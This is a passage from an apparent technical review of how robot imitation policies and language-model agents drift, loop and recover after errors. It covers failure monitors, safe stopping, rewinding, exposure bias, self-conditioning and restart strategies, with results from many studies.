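A person can handle failures that no corrector was trained on, and the takeovers can become training data, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments. But someone has to be available to respond to alarms. If one person supervises ten robots, and each completes one rollout a minute and succeeds 90% of the time, FIPER would raise about four alarms a minute at the threshold favoured in its paper, and TIDE would raise about one.

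If nobody is available, the robot has to stop safely. Son and colleagues describe two existing methods that check in advance whether a movement could cause a collision. PACS brakes along the path the policy had planned, while RAIL switches to a stopping plan that it has already verified. Braking along the planned path is also less likely than swerving to put the arm in an unfamiliar position. Some parts of the robot may need to stay on after it stops. For example, a gripper holding a full cup should keep holding it.

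### When the attempt to escape does harm

Interruptions can spoil rollouts that would have succeeded. Let p be the success rate without interventions, D the share of failures that the monitor detects, and F its false-alarm rate among successes. Let g be the share of detected failures that the intervention rescues, and h the share of interrupted successes that it spoils. Then

change in success = (1 − p) × D × g − p × F × h

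Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time and an intervention rescues half of the detected failures. With FIPER's favoured threshold (D = 0.91, F = 0.35), the intervention lowers overall success if it spoils more than about one in seven of the successes it interrupts. With TIDE's rates (D = 0.92, F = 0.02), it would help even if it spoiled all of them. With either monitor, the same intervention would help a policy that succeeds only half the time, even if it spoiled every success it interrupted.

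How a program intervenes also affects h. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that switching abruptly between a normal and a safety policy can hurt task performance. VLS reduces repeated switching by using two thresholds. It moves on to the next stage when the score exceeds the upper threshold and strengthens its guidance when the score drops below the lower one, so small changes between the two have no effect.

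Recovery can also become a loop. Rewind-IL sets no limit on the number of retries. It averaged only 1.26 recoveries per successful rollout, but that figure excludes rollouts that never succeeded. Suppose a policy can grasp a bowl in 60% of attempts from half of all positions, and never from the other half. Its first attempt succeeds 30% of the time. After one miss, the chance of success on the next attempt falls to 17%, because the robot is now more likely to be in a bad position. It falls to 8% after two misses and 4% after three. A limit of three or four attempts would therefore lose few successes in this example. Changing something between attempts would be better still, as Unstick does by making a planner less likely to repeat an action that has just failed.

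Returning to a checkpoint can be dangerous too. Zheng and colleagues move the arm directly there, which is safe in their tasks because nothing is in the way, but a hand inside a drawer might hit the drawer's front. They suggest retracing the recent movements in reverse, or using a motion planner in cluttered spaces. But an object may have fallen onto the old path, and reversing a push does not pull the object back. Collision avoidance should therefore keep running during recovery, as in Son and colleagues' system, where the controller checks the proximity sensors at every step.

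### A missed grasp

Suppose a robot closes its gripper 8 seconds into a 26-second rollout and misses a bowl. TIDE and a measure of unfamiliarity could both fail to detect this. The gripper's opening is more informative, but a bowl's rim may be only 3 mm thick, so a gripper holding it is hard to distinguish from one that is fully closed. A test lift of 2 cm is clearer, because the bowl rises only if the gripper holds it. A 3D check like CARE's takes about 0.24 seconds, or five steps at 20 steps a second. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 took an average of 3.4 seconds, or 68 steps, to make the same decision.

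| What the robot detects | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The bowl rises with the gripper | Continue, however unusual the image looks |
| The bowl stays down, but the policy is already reopening the gripper | Continue for about a second, then check again |
| The gripper is open, and the bowl is upright but slightly off its usual place | Steer towards the demonstrated approach |
| The gripper is closed and empty, the bowl is upright and within reach, and the way back is clear | Open the gripper, rewind to a position above the bowl and try again |
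| The bowl lies on its side | Use a corrector trained on tipped bowls, or stop if there is none |
| The bowl is broken or out of reach, a person is in the way, or no attempts remain | Stop and call a person |

The program should first check the conditions for stopping, because they apply whatever the gripper is doing. A high TIDE value or an unfamiliar image would justify making these checks sooner, but neither is enough to tell whether the gripper is empty.

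After a missed grasp, rewinding also has to return the arm to a position from before the gripper closed, with the fingers open. One of Rewind-IL's checkpoints may be the moment just after a grasp, and a miss can look similar enough that the program counts that checkpoint as passed. Rewinding there would return the arm to the bowl with its gripper still closed.

If carrying the bowl to the plate takes 6 seconds and each new attempt takes 4, the remaining 18 seconds allow three more attempts. By the estimate above, the third would have only a 4% chance of success if the robot kept repeating the same grasp, so before then it should try another part of the rim or call for help.

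## Do language-model agents drift and loop in the same way?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent also runs commands or calls other tools, reads the results, and chooses its next step. In both cases the model's output becomes part of its next input, so an early mistake can lead to inputs unlike its training text, much as a missed grasp can put a robot in a state unlike those in its training data.

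### Exposure bias

The first stage of training a language model is a form of behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. The model learns to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. When it writes alone, the probability of a text is

p(text) = π(x₁) × π(x₂|x₁) × π(x₃|x₁, x₂) × …

The formula for a robot's rollout also contained T, the probability of each next state. The formula for a language model that only generates text doesn't need T, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. T is needed again once the model uses tools, because their results are uncertain.

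During training, a language model predicts each token from correct earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias, a name that *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Ranzato and colleagues (2016). Bengio and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). At each training step, the model randomly receives either the true previous token or its own prediction, and its own predictions become more common as training proceeds.

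Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger, but its labels come from the original training text instead of an expert who sees what the model wrote. Suppose the training text is "She flew to Paris, France" and the model writes "Rome" instead of "Paris". Scheduled sampling still trains the model to continue with "France", whereas an expert would continue with "Italy".

Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) analysed text generation as imitation learning and found that errors accumulate and make the text worse. Perplexity, the usual measure of held-out error, does not capture this. But according to *Flipped Classroom* (2022), an earlier study by He and colleagues concluded that the effect is less serious than widely believed. In Foster and colleagues' bracket-closing test, the gap grew with length, but apparently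 because the task became more complex.

Repetition is the most visible failure. Models that always choose the most likely words tend to repeat themselves (Holtzman et al., 2020). This resembles a policy at a fixed point, except that the text keeps growing, so the state never exactly recurs. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several newer open models that reason at length before answering, and all of them looped when their choice of tokens was nearly deterministic. Models trained to imitate another model's text looped far more than the model they imitated.

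### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running sum. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

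A constant error rate would eventually produce an error in most runs too. If each turn is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of an error-free run falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns. That is 69 turns for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous sum, whether or not that sum was right. For example, if the last sum was 40 when it should have been 45, and the next number was 7, an answer of 47 counted as correct.

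Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of mistakes from the effect of a longer text by replacing the earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a correct history, but errors lowered their accuracy too.

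Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering resisted drift, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so the models may have avoided drift by ignoring them.

That may not work when a task requires the model to read earlier attempts. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check the solutions before solving the problem themselves. On hard problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 55% to 31%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. In further tests, models did worse even when told in the prompt that the solution was wrong.

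*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on an agent. Qwen3-8B, doing household chores in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could cause both the errors and the failures, so the researchers also paused runs and inserted up to three failed actions that left the simulated house unchanged. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered success, so the errors themselves accounted for only 1.9 to 3.8 points of the drop. Self-conditioning therefore occurs in this setting but probably explains only a small part of the 33-point gap.

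### How often do agents loop or recover?

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating a tool call and getting exactly the same result. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and found the same one each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. With the full history available, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs on interactive coding puzzles, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 34.0%.

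A single repeated call is enough to count, and many of these agents were therefore not trapped. But an agent can escape a loop and still fail. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent working on a mechanical puzzle eventually broke out of its loops, but had often used up its allowed actions by then.

Agents recover from many errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using desktop software corrected 54.8% of 1,202 errors without help. The rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 corrected 32.8% of 201 errors on websites. Half of the recoveries took no more than two steps on the desktop or three on the web, but the longest took 78. Yu and Qiu's robot arm recovered in 3% to 31% of cases, depending on the policy. The studies count errors differently, though, and clicking in the wrong field is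 easier to undo than dropping an object.

Other errors decide the outcome early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) repeatedly restarted coding agents from different points in 47 failed runs to estimate their chance of success at each point. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in every case the failure was decided before the agent stopped.

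*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 69 programming tasks in which agents keep building on their own code. As the tasks went on, the share of runs that had passed every step fell from 34.9% to 9.0%. The share of individual steps passed fell less, from 40.7% to 27.8%. Faults in the earlier code could explain why agents passed fewer of the later steps, but those steps may also have been harder.

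### Loops with other causes

An agent may loop because it has lost track of what it has done, so a loop does not prove that it has left its training data. Agents often replace older parts of their history with a summary to save space, which raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 29.0% to 57.3%. Chen, Singh and colleagues then removed the record of the latest tool call from 300 histories. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. Lost context does not explain every loop, however. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context.

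An agent can also repeat an action because a tool falsely reports that it failed. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents just after they had changed a database and replaced the success message with a false report of failure. In tasks where the change added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of continuations, compared with 4% after the true message. Trying again is reasonable if the tool reports that nothing has changed.

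Sometimes an agent loops because of a fault in the program around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes endless loops that arise because nothing in the code limits the number of steps or retries. Unclear goals may also cause loops, since an agent that cannot tell when it has finished may keep checking its work.

A long run doesn't mean that the agent is stuck, either. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), failed coding runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent. But among runs by different agents on the same task, the successful ones were 10% longer. Failed runs were probably longer overall because agents fail more often on harder tasks, which take more steps.

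### Where the parallel weakens

Developers also train current agents by reinforcement learning on their own rollouts, so the training data include states that the agents' mistakes lead to. In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to DAgger than to behavior cloning, though it uses rewards instead of expert labels. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may be why the reasoning models resisted self-conditioning.

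But rewarding only the final outcome may not be enough. In the ALFWorld experiments of Wang, An and colleagues, it barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate, which went from 31.4% to 31.2%, and the share of text taken up by failed actions rose from 6.7% to 8.7%. When the training also favoured runs with fewer invalid actions, the success rate reached 41.2% and that share fell to 2.8%.

Agents also get clearer feedback than most robots. A failed test may identify the faulty line of code, while a robot has to infer a missed grasp from its sensors. Even so, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. Of the 47 failed coding runs, 40 contained an explicit sign of failure after the first edit.

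An agent can easily reverse many of its actions, for example by restoring a file or going back to the previous web page. This helps explain how current agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By the formula above, a model that never corrected itself would need to get 99.9% of steps right to have an even chance of completing 693 steps without an error. The desktop agents that Duan and colleagues studied averaged more than one error per run, so they must have recovered from errors in some of their successful runs.

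### Clearing, restarting and blocking

An error can affect both an agent's context and its surroundings, and a program can reset either or both. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested the most drastic option, starting over, by replaying 147,002 recorded coding runs. The table compares this with other ways to escape an error. The scores measure task success, except for Pakhomov and colleagues, where the score is the share of the next few entries in a plan that the agent gets right.

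| Escape | Model | Change in score (percentage points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one failed turn | Qwen3-8B | +2.0 to +2.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Delete two failed turns | Qwen3-8B | +13.6 to +20.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Rewrite a wrong action as correct | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | −6.4 | Pakhomov and colleagues |
| Keep the wrong action, add a note with the right value | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.2 | Pakhomov and colleagues |
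| Start over within the same token budget | Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 | −5 to −8 | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Start over | Qwen3.6-27B | +0.2 | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Start over with the earlier edits available | Qwen3.6-27B | +5.2 | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Block repeated calls | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Train against loops | Qwen3-8B | +0.8 | Chen and colleagues |
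| Train against loops | Qwen3-32B | +7.1 | Chen and colleagues |

Deleting failed turns probably helped because the failed actions had not changed the simulated house, and because a shorter text helps by itself. In the test by Pakhomov and colleagues, the plan still contained a wrong value. Rewriting the record hid this value from the agent without correcting it, just as moving a robot's arm back doesn't pick up the bowl it dropped. The note worked better, but it supplied the correct value, which a real system may not know. A note that only pointed out the mistake had no clear effect.

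Restoring a checkpoint avoids this mismatch by resetting the context and the surroundings together. *AgentRewind* (2026) does this and adds a note about what failed, so that the agent can try something else. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that such notes can become outdated, because they may describe changes that the rollback has undone. Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo some external actions, such as sending an email.

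In the replays, a program stopped the half of runs it ranked lower after 20,000 tokens and started new attempts with the remaining 55,000. This lowered success, partly because the new attempts had to repeat the exploration. The program was also no better than chance at that stage at ranking a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task.

Srinivasan and colleagues quote the Qwen3.6-27B results, which come from the system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026). That system gives the new attempt the earlier attempt's edits as a removable layer, switched off at first, with a warning that the edits may be wrong.

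When a program refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, Qwen3-8B still proposed them in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the program. Chen, Singh and colleagues therefore trained the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop over the one that had continued it. In runs that used summaries, this training cut the loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run length from 15 steps to fewer than 5.

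However, success barely rose, and some runs may be shorter only because the model guessed an answer sooner. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training. Ending the repetition did not necessarily solve the task, as with the planner whose pusher kept moving while the block stayed still.
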